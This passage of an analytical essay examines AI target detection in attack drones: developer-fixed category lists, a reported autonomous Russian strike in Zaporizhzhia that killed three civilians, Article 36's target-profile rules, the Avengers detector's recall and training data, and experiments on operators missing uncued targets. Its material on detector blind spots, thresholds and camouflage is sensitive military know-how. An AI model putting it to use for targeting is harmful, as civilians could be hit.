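Developers fix the list of categories before they train the detector, possibly months before anyone flies it. The company that makes ZIR trained its network on a database it built for the purpose. Since the module fits any FPV drone, a brigade that buys it gets the company's categories wherever it fights. CSIS describes a wider pattern in Ukraine, where companies build target-recognition software as a standalone product for many platforms. One company's choice of labels can therefore limit operators on many kinds of drone.

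The state can influence the category lists through its data. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that Ukraine's defence ministry would let partner companies train models on its battlefield archive while keeping control of the data. The ministry had already used the archive to train Delta, its battlefield command system. If the archive comes with labels, companies will find it easiest to train their models on the categories the annotators marked, and many products could fail to recognise the same kinds of object.

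Units can narrow the developer's list of categories but cannot add to it. Azov's planners decide which types of vehicle a drone should look for on a given road, and a TFL-1 pilot can switch to the mode for armour. To add "antenna", the developer has to collect and label images, retrain the network, test it and install the new version on the drones. A unit that finds a new kind of target is therefore unlikely to have a category for it within the week.

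Military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, said that such a drone does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. Euromaidan Press reported that the defence ministry describes drones that automatically mark a "valid" target. Given Hetman's point, "valid" can mean only that an object resembles something on the list.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

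On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded against a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The following month, the New York Times published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

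According to these sources, Russian operators programmed the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. It kept its course by comparing landmarks with terrain images stored on board. Near the station, its software searched for objects it was trained to recognise and chose the aim point, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

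A boxes-only interface would have required an operator to click on one of the tanks the detector had boxed, but on this account nobody did. Somebody had put propane tanks on the category list and somebody had chosen the station, and together those decisions meant an attack on the tanks there. If the detector found several, a rule had to settle which one to hit. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), a Polish retelling, mentions priorities loaded into the onboard computer in advance. Nobody could check who was standing near the tanks before the drone dived.

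Spider's Web also concludes that a machine, not a human, decided to kill civilians. I think that goes too far. Nothing in Kramer's account suggests that the detector picked out a person, and people sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its tests at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres, for reasons that are unclear. Russian drones were also hitting other petrol stations that summer. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026) describes one attack near the centre of Kharkiv and another in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting.

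Ukraine has run its own tests. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said a fully autonomous Ukrainian system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian summary of the Times's reporting. An army's fuel tank and a petrol station's may look similar to a camera. Both sides' detectors may have a category for fuel tanks, but the lawfulness of an attack depends on whose fuel it is and where people send the drone, which the category list doesn't include.

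### How far the account is confirmed

On the morning of the strike, 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (2026) carried a report from the head of the regional administration that a petrol station had been attacked and three people wounded. Цензор.НЕТ reports that two of the victims later died.

The evidence that the drone chose its own aim point is thinner, and most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones had no antennas for a remote operator, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot steered it by radio. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna would not prove the drone chose its own aim point, because it could have followed a preprogrammed route.

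Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are powerful enough to run a detector. Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had survived largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Even if that drone carried the same computer, it might have needed it just to compare landmarks with its stored images.

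The case for autonomous choice therefore depends on the software. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and that its code showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Kramer's article names propane tanks, and Цензор.НЕТ mentions petrol stations as well. None of these accounts describes an independent examination of the code. The code would show what the drone could look for, but not what it did on that flight. Because the drone hit a wall, the point of impact doesn't show where it was heading. This is presumably why the sources say "most likely" about the tanks.

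On 3 July, before the strike, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers against the city. This gives the officials' account some support, since it shows they didn't invent the explanation after the deaths. I think the account is probably right about the drone's design, but I'm less sure about its description of the last seconds.

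Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Earlier deaths may have gone undocumented. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judged that Russia had likely already fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone, and had continued to develop it despite civilian casualties.

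Spider's Web reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now put plastic covers by propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If so, they are trying to keep the tanks out of a detector's candidate set. That might work against a drone looking for tanks, though the drone could attack a fuel pump instead. It would not stop a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

### Article 36's proposal to regulate target profiles

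Moyes's *Target profiles*, written seven years before the strike, describes the same mechanism. It defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A gunner or bomber crew attacks at a time and place that a person has chosen. In the systems that concern Moyes, a machine analyses sensor data and applies force wherever the conditions are met, without a person evaluating the data.

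Landmines are Moyes's simplest example. An anti-personnel mine might go off under any weight above 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The designers intend to hit soldiers and vehicles, but the mine responds to pressure, so the profile only approximates the intention. Researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can briefly press down with more than 150 kilograms of force, according to a press report Moyes cites. Similarly, the category "truck" approximates an intention to hit military supply vehicles.

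He would regulate profiles because every such weapon, simple or advanced, must have one. States at the UN talks in Geneva had spent years arguing about where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins, and a rule about profiles doesn't depend on where that line falls. Such a rule also has precedents. In landmine negotiations, states had already argued about fuzes so sensitive that an anti-vehicle mine would behave like an anti-personnel one.

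The main rules he suggests are:

- a ban on target profiles that represent people;
- a ban on profiles that change, or that the system develops itself, during use;
- where a profile fits both civilian and military objects, a ban on using it where the two mix, or a duty to keep civilians out of the area;
- a duty on users to understand what fits the profile, including things they do not mean to attack;
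- limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, so that a commander can still make a legal judgement about each attack.

If ZIR really can choose targets itself, these rules would require removing "infantry" from its list. "Car", "minivan" and "truck" could be used only where there were no civilian vehicles, and "tank" and "artillery" could stay.

The rules would do less about the Zaporizhzhia strike. A profile for propane tanks doesn't represent people, and its purpose is easy to understand. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it changed in flight. The rule on mixed areas would probably prohibit its use in a city, but existing law already forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations. Moyes treats his objection to profiles that identify people as separate from an objection to any harm that people suffer, so his ban on such profiles would not have covered the three who died.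 Rules on target profiles mostly help commanders who want to hit lawful targets avoid hitting something else, and they add little when a commander intends to attack a civilian object.

Machine learning causes a different problem, because nobody can state a detector's trigger condition as a rule, as they can for a mine. The condition is whatever pushes the network's score for "truck" above the threshold. Moyes recognises this, and notes that the things a network mistakes for a target may have no similarity to it that a human can see. He expects testing to have shown commanders what will trigger an attack, but doesn't expect them to know the sensor values.

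The main difficulty is deciding how much testing is enough. Requiring users to know everything that fits the profile would ban almost every weapon that uses a neural network to pick its own targets, but if a good test report were enough, the rule would depend on what the testers thought to include. Moyes gives the example of a sensor that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. Someone who tested it only on armoured vehicles could wrongly tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles.

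### Is a boxes-only list a target profile?

On Moyes's definition, the answer seems to be no. Target profiles belong to systems that apply force without a human evaluating the sensor data, but with a boxes-only interface an operator looks at the picture and clicks. In an endnote, he puts weapons of this kind in a separate group, in which a person specifies the object, or at least a particular sensor signal, and the weapon then guides itself to it. His example is missiles whose operator selects a radar signal.

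But in another endnote, Moyes quotes a report on US Army weapon stations to show that the defence industry also uses the term. The stations' software searches the field of view for "known target profiles" and highlights them for the shooter. Here the term covers the list that determines what the software highlights, even though a person decides whether to fire. Moyes doesn't discuss the difference.

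A target profile prevents attacks on anything that doesn't match it and triggers an attack on something that does.

| Arrangement | Must an object match the list before the drone can attack it? | Can a match lead to an attack without a person approving that object? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free cursor alone | No | No |
| Highlights over a free cursor | No | No |
| Boxes-only interface | Yes | No |
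| Machine choice | Yes | Yes |

The list behind a boxes-only interface does the first of these but not the second. Counting the operator's click as one more condition in the profile would get around this, but it would also give every rifle a target profile, since a rifle fires when someone pulls the trigger. The term would then no longer distinguish some weapons from others.

Moyes's duty to understand the target profile applies well to detector boxes, because an operator who doesn't know that "truck" includes ambulances and fire engines will misread the screen. His ban on profiles that represent people applies less well. He objects to killing people on the basis of a few data points, and an operator who studies the person in the box is using more information than that, though an operator with five seconds and a blurred picture may not be using much more.

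His rules also cover omissions only briefly. He mentions that a narrow profile may miss intended targets, but treats this as a limit on a weapon's usefulness. When an operator can choose only from boxes, an omission might also affect civilians. An operator who cannot designate an antenna may instead choose the van parked beside it, while knowing less about what the van is used for.

The distinction between the two functions can also disappear after the operator selects a target. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. Somebody may well have specified the vehicle, but the tracking software determined what the drone hit. If a drone uses its category list to find a lost target again, the list works as a full target profile during that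 search, because a match determines where the drone strikes.

A manufacturer could remove the need for an operator's click without changing the category list, so that a match alone would always be enough for an attack. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told NPR that this kind of image recognition can be used to choose a target autonomously, though he described drones that make their own targeting decisions as a future development. States reviewing a drone that lets its operator select only objects the software has boxed therefore have good reason to test its categories as if a match were already enough for an attack. ZIR's "car" category would fail that test almost anywhere civilians drive. The reviewers could then ask the developer to delete the category, which would also stop the operator from selecting cars full of soldiers, or keep it and insist on a design in which the software cannot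 attack a car without a person's approval.

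## Training data and missed objects: Ukraine's Avengers detector

Few makers of attack drones publish error rates, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has published a detection rate for Avengers, software that searches the video that drones send back to military staff. The ministry says Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha, the video-streaming module of the Delta command system, and takes 2.2 seconds to detect one item.

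The ministry also lets companies train their own detectors on its data through a platform called Avengers Labs. The platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames, mostly from Delta, in categories that include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models there, and three of the resulting products are already in combat use, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, serves more than 100 companies but focuses on intercepting aerial targets, so it matters less for drones that attack vehicles.

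Avengers doesn't limit what a drone pilot can strike. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* explains that it works across many video feeds rather than inside one aircraft. Staff choose which feeds to watch while the software checks all the connected video, and an analyst who notices a truck the software hasn't boxed can still log it. Detectors on board drones are different networks, usually small enough to run on a cheap chip, and they may find more or less than 70% of the vehicles in view.

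Detectors on drones with and without an operator share training data. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers frames. In one, an operator acquires a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end of its flight. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts on its "mission logic". A gap in the frames can therefore affect both.

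### What the 70% counts

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has used the same 70% figure for different claims. Its *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* gives an accuracy of about 70% in identifying "unique pieces of equipment" and adds that night detection is still in development. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* carried that statement in October 2025. By August 2026 the ministry was claiming 70% for all enemy targets, by day and by night, in more than 100,000 video streams a month. The detector may have improved while harder tasks kept the average the same, or a press office may have reused an old figure. Trade and military publications that repeat the figure take it from the ministry.

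Calculating the share of targets detected requires knowing how many targets there were, and the ministry hasn't explained how it counts them. If annotators mark the targets they see in the video, the total leaves out any vehicle hidden well enough to fool them, and the true recall is below 70%.

The phrase "unique pieces of equipment" suggests that each vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in. If so, a truck that has a box for two seconds and none for the next thirty still counts as detected. Suppose every vehicle gets ten chances of a box, and 70% of vehicles get at least one. If the chances are independent, the probability of a box on each is only about 11%, since $1 - 0.887^{10} \approx 0.70$. Successive frames look much alike, so the real probability would be between 11% and 70%. That probability matters more to a drone operator than the published figure, because the operator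 picks from the boxes on the screen at one moment.

Recall also means little without precision, and the ministry has published neither a false detection rate nor the confidence threshold behind the 70%. In October 2025 it said that updates had greatly reduced false detections and repeated alerts on stationary objects, but it gave no numbers. Such numbers exist for some other Ukrainian systems. For example, CSIS reports a false positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a microphone network that listens for drones and missiles.

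The head of one company that trained a combat model on Avengers Labs claimed fewer than 5% false positives in training, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. The summary doesn't give the model's recall, and almost any detector could achieve that false positive figure with a high enough confidence threshold, at the expense of missing more objects. The summary also doesn't make clear what the 5% is a share of. If it means 5% of frames, a drone that processes 30 frames a second would show a false box more than once a second on average.

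### Choosing among three vehicles

Suppose an onboard detector has a 70% chance of drawing a box around each vehicle when the operator chooses a target. If three vehicles are in view and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one box is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%, and the probability of three boxes is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. The operator would nearly always have at least one vehicle to select, but usually not all three.

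Assuming that the detector finds or misses each vehicle independently is convenient but unrealistic on a battlefield. Three trucks parked together have the same light and weather, are about the same distance from the camera, and may be under the same netting. If the detector draws no box around one, it is more likely to miss the others too. Differences between vehicles have another effect, since a crew may hide one and leave the rest in the open. The table compares invented cases in which the average chance of a box is 70%.

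| Case | No boxes | One or two boxes | Three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, 70% for each vehicle | 2.7% | 63.0% | 34.3% |
| Clear half the time (95% each), foggy half the time (45% each) | 8.3% | 44.3% | 47.4% |
| The detector boxes all three or none | 30.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Two vehicles in the open (90% each), one under a net (30%) | 0.7% | 75.0% | 24.3% |

Conditions that affect all the vehicles at once, such as fog, make an empty screen more common. In the foggy half of the second case, the operator gets no boxes 17% of the time and boxes on all three vehicles only 9% of the time. If intelligence has reported vehicles in the area, an empty screen at least gives the operator reason to suspect a miss and fly closer or look harder.

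Missing the netted vehicle is a worse problem. In the last case, the operator has at least one box to choose 99.3% of the time, but 70% of the time the detector draws no box around the vehicle under the net. Armies tend to hide what they value most, so the missed vehicle may well be the air defence launcher and the boxed ones its supply trucks. An operator who can select only boxed objects would then attack a truck and might never learn that the launcher was there.

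### What five million frames leave out

Some of the Avengers team's early training images quickly went out of date. In 2022 the team trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads to track Russian columns as they advanced. CSIS reports that the models became much less useful after the Russian army retreated from northern Ukraine, because little equipment moved along those roads. The team switched to drone footage, where the angle, resolution and size of objects vary far more, and had to build a new dataset.

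That dataset is smaller than some press accounts suggest. UNIAN's summary refers to five million videos, but the ministry counts five million frames, which at 30 a second would make only about 46 hours of continuous footage. The frames do come from many places. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* mentions tens of thousands of combat flights, or roughly a hundred frames per flight. Frames from one flight mostly show the same vehicles in the same weather, so the number of flights is a better guide to the dataset's variety than the number of frames.

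Variety also depends on what people recorded and labelled. The frames come from reconnaissance and strike drones, so they mostly show equipment that somebody had already found. If annotators overlook a well-hidden tank, training treats it as background, and the network learns to ignore hidden tanks it should detect. Annotators can reduce this problem by using later frames, taken when the drone was closer, to label the earlier ones.

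Rare equipment poses a simpler problem. According to UNIAN, a developer on Avengers Labs starts by picking thousands or tens of thousands of images of the type of target the weapon should hit. There are enough images of tanks and trucks, but there may not be enough of a new type of radar of which the Russian army has a dozen. Commanders often want to destroy this rare equipment most.

Camouflage changes faster than the training data. CSIS reports that the Avengers team tests its models on a separate set of images, which for a given tank includes unusual colours, foliage and anti-drone nets. This is a sensible test of known camouflage, but it can't include a new kind until someone has filmed and labelled examples. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry also holds footage back for a time before companies can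 train on it, to protect soldiers in the field. As a rough best case, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, then updates every microphone station remotely. Images probably take longer, because people have to draw the boxes.

The Avengers team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, beat one large model. Specializing makes the onboard software faster and more accurate on that kind of footage, but performance drops more sharply on other footage. A developer can filter the platform for tanks in winter or trucks at night. A model trained mainly on winter tanks may do well until the snow melts, and the drone's screen would not show that the model no longer suited the conditions.

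Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles "even in fog, snow, or low light", but CSIS lists camouflage, decoys, fog, snow and darkness among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. Both could be right, because a detector that finds only one camouflaged vehicle in ten can still be said to detect them. Separate recall figures for clear days, fog and night would settle the question, but the ministry has published only the average.

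Claims about recognition range differ just as much. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Better cameras and larger targets probably explain part of the gap. For an operator with a cheap analogue camera, the manufacturer's account is safer to plan with, and it implies that most detection boxes appear only in the last seconds of flight.

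### Using the data in another war

The British government has arranged for up to 12 companies to train models on Avengers Labs. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said possible uses included decision support and target identification. Britain could use such a model in Ukraine's war, which the data fits well, or on its own drones elsewhere.

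Kateryna Bondar of CSIS warned that the data may work less well in conflicts with other weapons and equipment, according to Слово и Дело's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026). In a desert, for example, vehicles have different colours, shadows and heat signatures. If a detector has learned "truck" from Russian army lorries on Ukrainian roads, nobody can know how it will score another country's civilian pickups and overloaded lorries until it is tested there. It may draw no box around some of them and give others high scores for a military label.

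Слово и Дело reports that the licences contain no separate provisions on human rights, and that Ukraine expects the governments receiving access to be responsible for complying with the Geneva Conventions. A government that buys a finished drone from one of its own companies would then need to test the detector on local traffic itself, because the Ukrainian ministry can't run that test for it and the frames can't replace it.

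### Children and other civilians

Avengers Labs has an "infantry" category, and none of the categories the ministry names is for civilians. UNIAN reports that many of the clips show drones chasing Russian soldiers, so the people in the training images are presumably almost all adult men in military clothing.

A child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and a person in a wheelchair has a different outline from a soldier on foot. A detector trained on such footage would probably miss both more often, but only a test that counts them separately could show by how much. An overall recall for "infantry" would not show the difference, since the test images contain few children or wheelchair users, if any.

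When the detector misses a child, an operator with a boxes-only interface cannot designate the child but can still attack a truck beside them, which is often the greater danger. An operator who relies on boxes to check for bystanders would see a truck and an empty road. If the detector does box the child, the label would be "infantry", which is worse. A civilian category would reduce the danger of missing a child only if its recall were high, and an operator used to seeing civilians marked might trust an unmarked road too much.

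### Who sets the threshold

Developers get the first chance to set the threshold. UNITED24 Media reports that on Avengers Labs they submit training and validation code to a secure platform and cannot copy the data. They judge a model by its false detections and misses, and once both look acceptable they can load it onto the drone's fire-control computer. Слово и Дело reports that companies cannot watch the videos directly. A developer may therefore know how many vehicles the detector misses at a given threshold but not what they had in common, unless the platform breaks the results down by camouflage, distance and weather.

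For Avengers in Vezha, the ministry's own team presumably sets the threshold, and it has good reason to set it fairly high. Vezha handles more than 100,000 streams a month, or over 3,300 a day. If each stream produced one false box that took an analyst ten seconds to dismiss, staff would spend about nine hours a day on false alarms. A missed truck is less serious here than on a drone, because an analyst watching the feed may still spot it.

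The best threshold for a drone depends on whether an operator approves each target. A company might equip its drones with a model and threshold that worked well for staff video. That threshold would probably hide too many targets from an operator with a boxes-only interface, and it might let through too many wrong boxes on a drone that attacks without approval.

Units in the field seem to have less say. According to UNIAN, a category on the Avengers Labs menu, such as "tanks", becomes an item on the weapon's own menu. A soldier selects it and launches the drone, which then searches by itself. In this description, the soldier chooses the category but does not set the score threshold. A commander might reasonably want a different threshold for a village than for a road used only by the army, and could have one if the developer supplied two or three tested settings.

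Giving each operator a dial would be more flexible. Someone looking for a hidden launcher could lower the threshold and accept the extra boxes, then raise it again near houses. But an operator with an empty screen, a draining battery and orders to find a target would be tempted to turn the dial down until something appeared. Earlier test results, including any coverage guarantee, would also stop applying once the operator moved the dial beyond the tested range. Fixed settings with visible labels would avoid most of these problems and let investigators establish afterwards which setting was in use.

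### What detectors find that people overlook

Developers answer criticism about missed objects by pointing out that people miss them too. UNIAN's summary opens with a winter forest where a person may notice nothing among the black trunks, shadows and patches of snow, while a detector puts a red rectangle around a tiny human figure. CSIS notes that tired or distracted analysts overlook things, and that Avengers developers concentrated on small objects in poor footage because people find those hardest to see. Ukrinform's *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week* reported an earlier ministry claim that the software reduces errors caused by fatigue.

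The argument is convincing for staff video. The Modern War Institute points out that the practical alternative is people staring at screens for hours, with many feeds going unwatched. A detector that finds 70% of the vehicles in an unwatched video is finding vehicles that staff would otherwise have missed. But Vezha also uses AI to rank the feeds, and staff give lower priority to those over apparently empty fields. When the detector misses a vehicle hidden under netting, the feed can look emptier than it is, so a person is less likely to find the vehicle.

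The argument supports some drone interfaces much better than others. Suppose that an operator alone would notice 60% of the lawful targets in view, that the detector boxes 70%, and that their misses are independent. With a free cursor and no detector, the operator can attack 60% of the targets. If the operator can select only boxed targets, the limit is 70%, however many the operator notices. If the detector highlights targets but the cursor stays free, the operator and detector together find $1 - 0.4 \times 0.3$, or 88%. The real gain would be smaller because fog and good camouflage hinder both people and detectors, so their misses overlap more than this calculation assumes. The 88% figure also assumes that the boxes don't distract the operator from everything else.

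The 60% figure is invented because public claims about human error don't include a measured rate. A useful test would give operators and a detector the same unseen footage, with vehicle positions confirmed on the ground, and count what each found alone and what they found together. It would also need to include civilians. The person in the winter forest could be a soldier or a villager hiding from soldiers, and a detector that is better than people at finding one will usually be better at finding the other.

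## Experiments on what people miss outside the marked targets

An operator with a free cursor can attack a target that has no box, but only after noticing it. Since the 1990s, psychologists who study military displays have tested whether people notice unmarked targets. They mark some targets in a scene, leave others unmarked, and count the ones people find. They call the marks cues, a term that also covers a detector's boxes.

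The standard explanation of why cues help also suggests how they could do harm. Someone searching without help inspects objects one after another and, on average, gets through half of them before reaching the target. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, a dissertation on cues in headsets, gives the usual formula for search time:

$$T = a + \frac{tN}{2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects, $t$ is the time to inspect one, and $a$ is the time to confirm the find. A correct cue leads the searcher straight to the target, so the time falls to $a + t$. With 20 objects, half a second to inspect each and one second to confirm, an unaided search takes 6 seconds on average and a cued search takes 1.5. The searcher saves those 4.5 seconds by not looking at the other objects, and so loses the chance to come across any more important target among them.

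*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road study of displays that project information into the user's view, reviews older experiments in which people busy with one task often missed an unexpected event, even when it happened where they were looking.

### A nuclear device beside a tank

The clearest measurement of what people miss outside the marked targets comes from *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, a report by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) for the US Army Research Laboratory. Eight civilians at the University of Illinois and eight Army personnel played scouts, searching hilly terrain projected on three walls of a room for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view. The display cued every tank and half the mines,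 but none of the soldiers. The cue was an arrow that pointed toward the target and turned into a lock-on reticle once the target came into view.

One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which the display never cued. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. The device stood out more from the background than the other targets did, and it was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier.

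Participants found 72% of the devices near an uncued soldier but only 53% of those near a cued tank. They found 98% of the tanks and soldiers. The Army participants showed the same pattern as the civilians. Cues helped people find mines much faster, but people found cued and uncued mines about equally often.

The tanks differed from the soldiers in more than the cue, which weakens the comparison, and the report acknowledges that the experiment never compared the two without cues. Perhaps a tank draws the eye away from a nuclear device even without a cue. Participants could also report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank could not report the device, even if they would have seen it a second later. When people did find a device near a cued tank, they found it slightly faster than they found the tanks. This fits the idea that participants reported whichever object they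 noticed first, which was often the cued tank.

Ending the search at the first find would make the result look worse than real life for many uses of a display. It is realistic for a one-way attack drone, which hits only one target. An operator who locks on to the first boxed truck also stops searching.

How the display presented its symbols also mattered. Half the participants saw symbols tied to the landscape, so that the reticle sat on the target, and the other half saw symbols at a fixed place on the display. The first group found the nuclear device 17% more often. The improvement also appeared near soldiers, where there was no reticle, and Yeh and colleagues attribute it to symbols that merge with the scene, such as a compass scale drawn along the horizon, rather than to the precise marking of targets. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector's box, which looks much like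 a reticle on the target, would have the same effect. They returned to the subject in a journal article, *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999).

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

All the cues in the 1998 experiment were correct, but real detectors make mistakes. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, compared cues that were 100% reliable with cues that were 75% reliable. Sixteen military personnel searched simulated terrain for camouflaged targets; half steered through the terrain and half watched. Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. With the less reliable cues, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object.

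The journal article *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes the task as piloting an unmanned aircraft, so this is the closest of the early experiments to a drone operator's work. It adds that the less reliable cues also helped less with the expected targets. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports the same finding on reliability. The three publications appear to describe a single group of 16 people, so they are better counted as one experiment than as three.

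As a detector's boxes become more trustworthy, it misses fewer targets, but the operator may become less likely to spot the ones it still misses. The total number of targets found can still rise, because fewer are left for the operator to spot. But objects outside the detector's category list, such as the generator in the invented frame, may be missed more often, because the improved detector still doesn't mark them.

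### An experiment where missing marks did no harm

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, got a result that seems to contradict the nuclear device experiment. They asked 140 students and paid online workers to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. The pictures contained up to eight tanks, and a tank icon floated above some of the objects to help participants.

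For one group, the system's only errors were failures to mark tanks with an icon. These participants never did worse than they had without icons, even when the system marked only a quarter of the tanks. They made up for the missing icons by searching longer, which they reported was more tiring. Monfort and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people did better with a system that missed as many as 70% of the targets than they did searching unaided.

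In the other group, every tank had an icon, but so did some of the houses. Even a fairly small number of wrong icons made these people miss more tanks than they had without help. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing icons. They also spent less time on each picture as the errors increased, and distance made the problem worse.

The results probably differ from those of the 1998 experiment because the unmarked objects were different and the search stopped at a different point. In the grassland pictures, the unmarked objects were tanks like the marked ones. Participants had practised with a system that was right only 25% of the time, and they had to find every tank. The nuclear device was rare and differed from the other targets, and the trial ended when participants found their first target. A truck that the detector scores just below the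 threshold resembles the unmarked tanks, and a generator beside a boxed truck resembles the nuclear device. An operator with a single drone is also looking for one target to hit, so even the truck may go unnoticed.

The result for wrong icons weakens the case for a low confidence threshold, because it suggests that wrong boxes can make people overlook real targets, including boxed ones. If the operator has a free cursor and time to search, leaving a few targets unboxed may be better than cluttering the picture, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a boxes-only interface.

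### Newer experiments

Later work confirms that cues speed up search, but finds weaker evidence of a drawback. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), 56 participants searched a complex scene with an augmented-reality headset, which overlays symbols on the real world. An arrow pointing to the target saved about 10 seconds compared with searching without a cue, and about 2 seconds compared with a small map showing the target's position. In an earlier experiment that Warden describes, error-free cues cut search time by an average of 3.28 seconds and errors by 6.73%.

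Warden then ran three experiments that repeated the main features of the nuclear device test. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. They searched first on a wide desktop screen, then through a headset, and finally in a moving virtual scene. Cues improved the search in all three experiments, but there was only a trend towards missing the uncued, high-priority target.

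A trend could mean that the loss is real but small, or that it varies too much from person to person for experiments of this size to measure. I take it as a reason to doubt that boxes always cause a loss as large as the 19 percentage points in the 1998 experiment. It gives little reason to think there is no loss.

### From the laboratory to the last seconds of an attack

In all these experiments the researchers decided where the marks went. A detector running on combat video puts marks in less convenient places, may show several at once, and can drop a box from one frame to the next. The results are still useful, but each difference raises or lowers how much an operator is likely to miss outside the marks.

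Time is the most important difference between the experiments and a drone attack. Participants in the 1998 experiment typically took between 5 and 15 seconds to find a target, and those who searched the grassland pictures spent an average of 11.8 seconds on each. A Hornet in its dive covers its target acquisition distance in five to nine seconds. Participants in the grassland experiment avoided any loss by searching longer when boxes were missing, but an operator can't do that during a dive. Conditions are much closer to the grassland experiment while the drone is cruising along a road, and an operator who looks beyond the boxes then has a reasonable chance of seeing something else.

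Surprises are also rarer in real operations than in the experiment. The scouts knew about the nuclear device, had seen one in practice, and encountered it in one trial out of ten. A drone operator may fly for weeks without seeing a particular kind of radar. If the experiment is a guide, that operator would be more likely to miss the radar than the scouts were to miss the device.

Other differences should help the drone operator notice unmarked objects. The scouts had to turn their heads to search three walls, so a cue on one wall could take the others out of view. A drone's picture fits on one screen, so an operator looking at a boxed truck has the rest of the frame only a few centimetres away. Inattentional blindness can still make people miss objects in plain view.

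Experience may help too. The Army participants had learned to search the ground in front of hills before the valleys, but this didn't help in the simulator because the researchers had not placed the targets as an army would. On a real battlefield, someone who knows where crews hide launchers can look there regardless of where the boxes are. Combat also motivates people more than course credit or a three-dollar payment. Monfort and colleagues agree, but expect even highly motivated soldiers to lose concentration over a long watch.

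More realistic imagery is unlikely to stop people from missing things outside the marked targets. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, people relied more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic.

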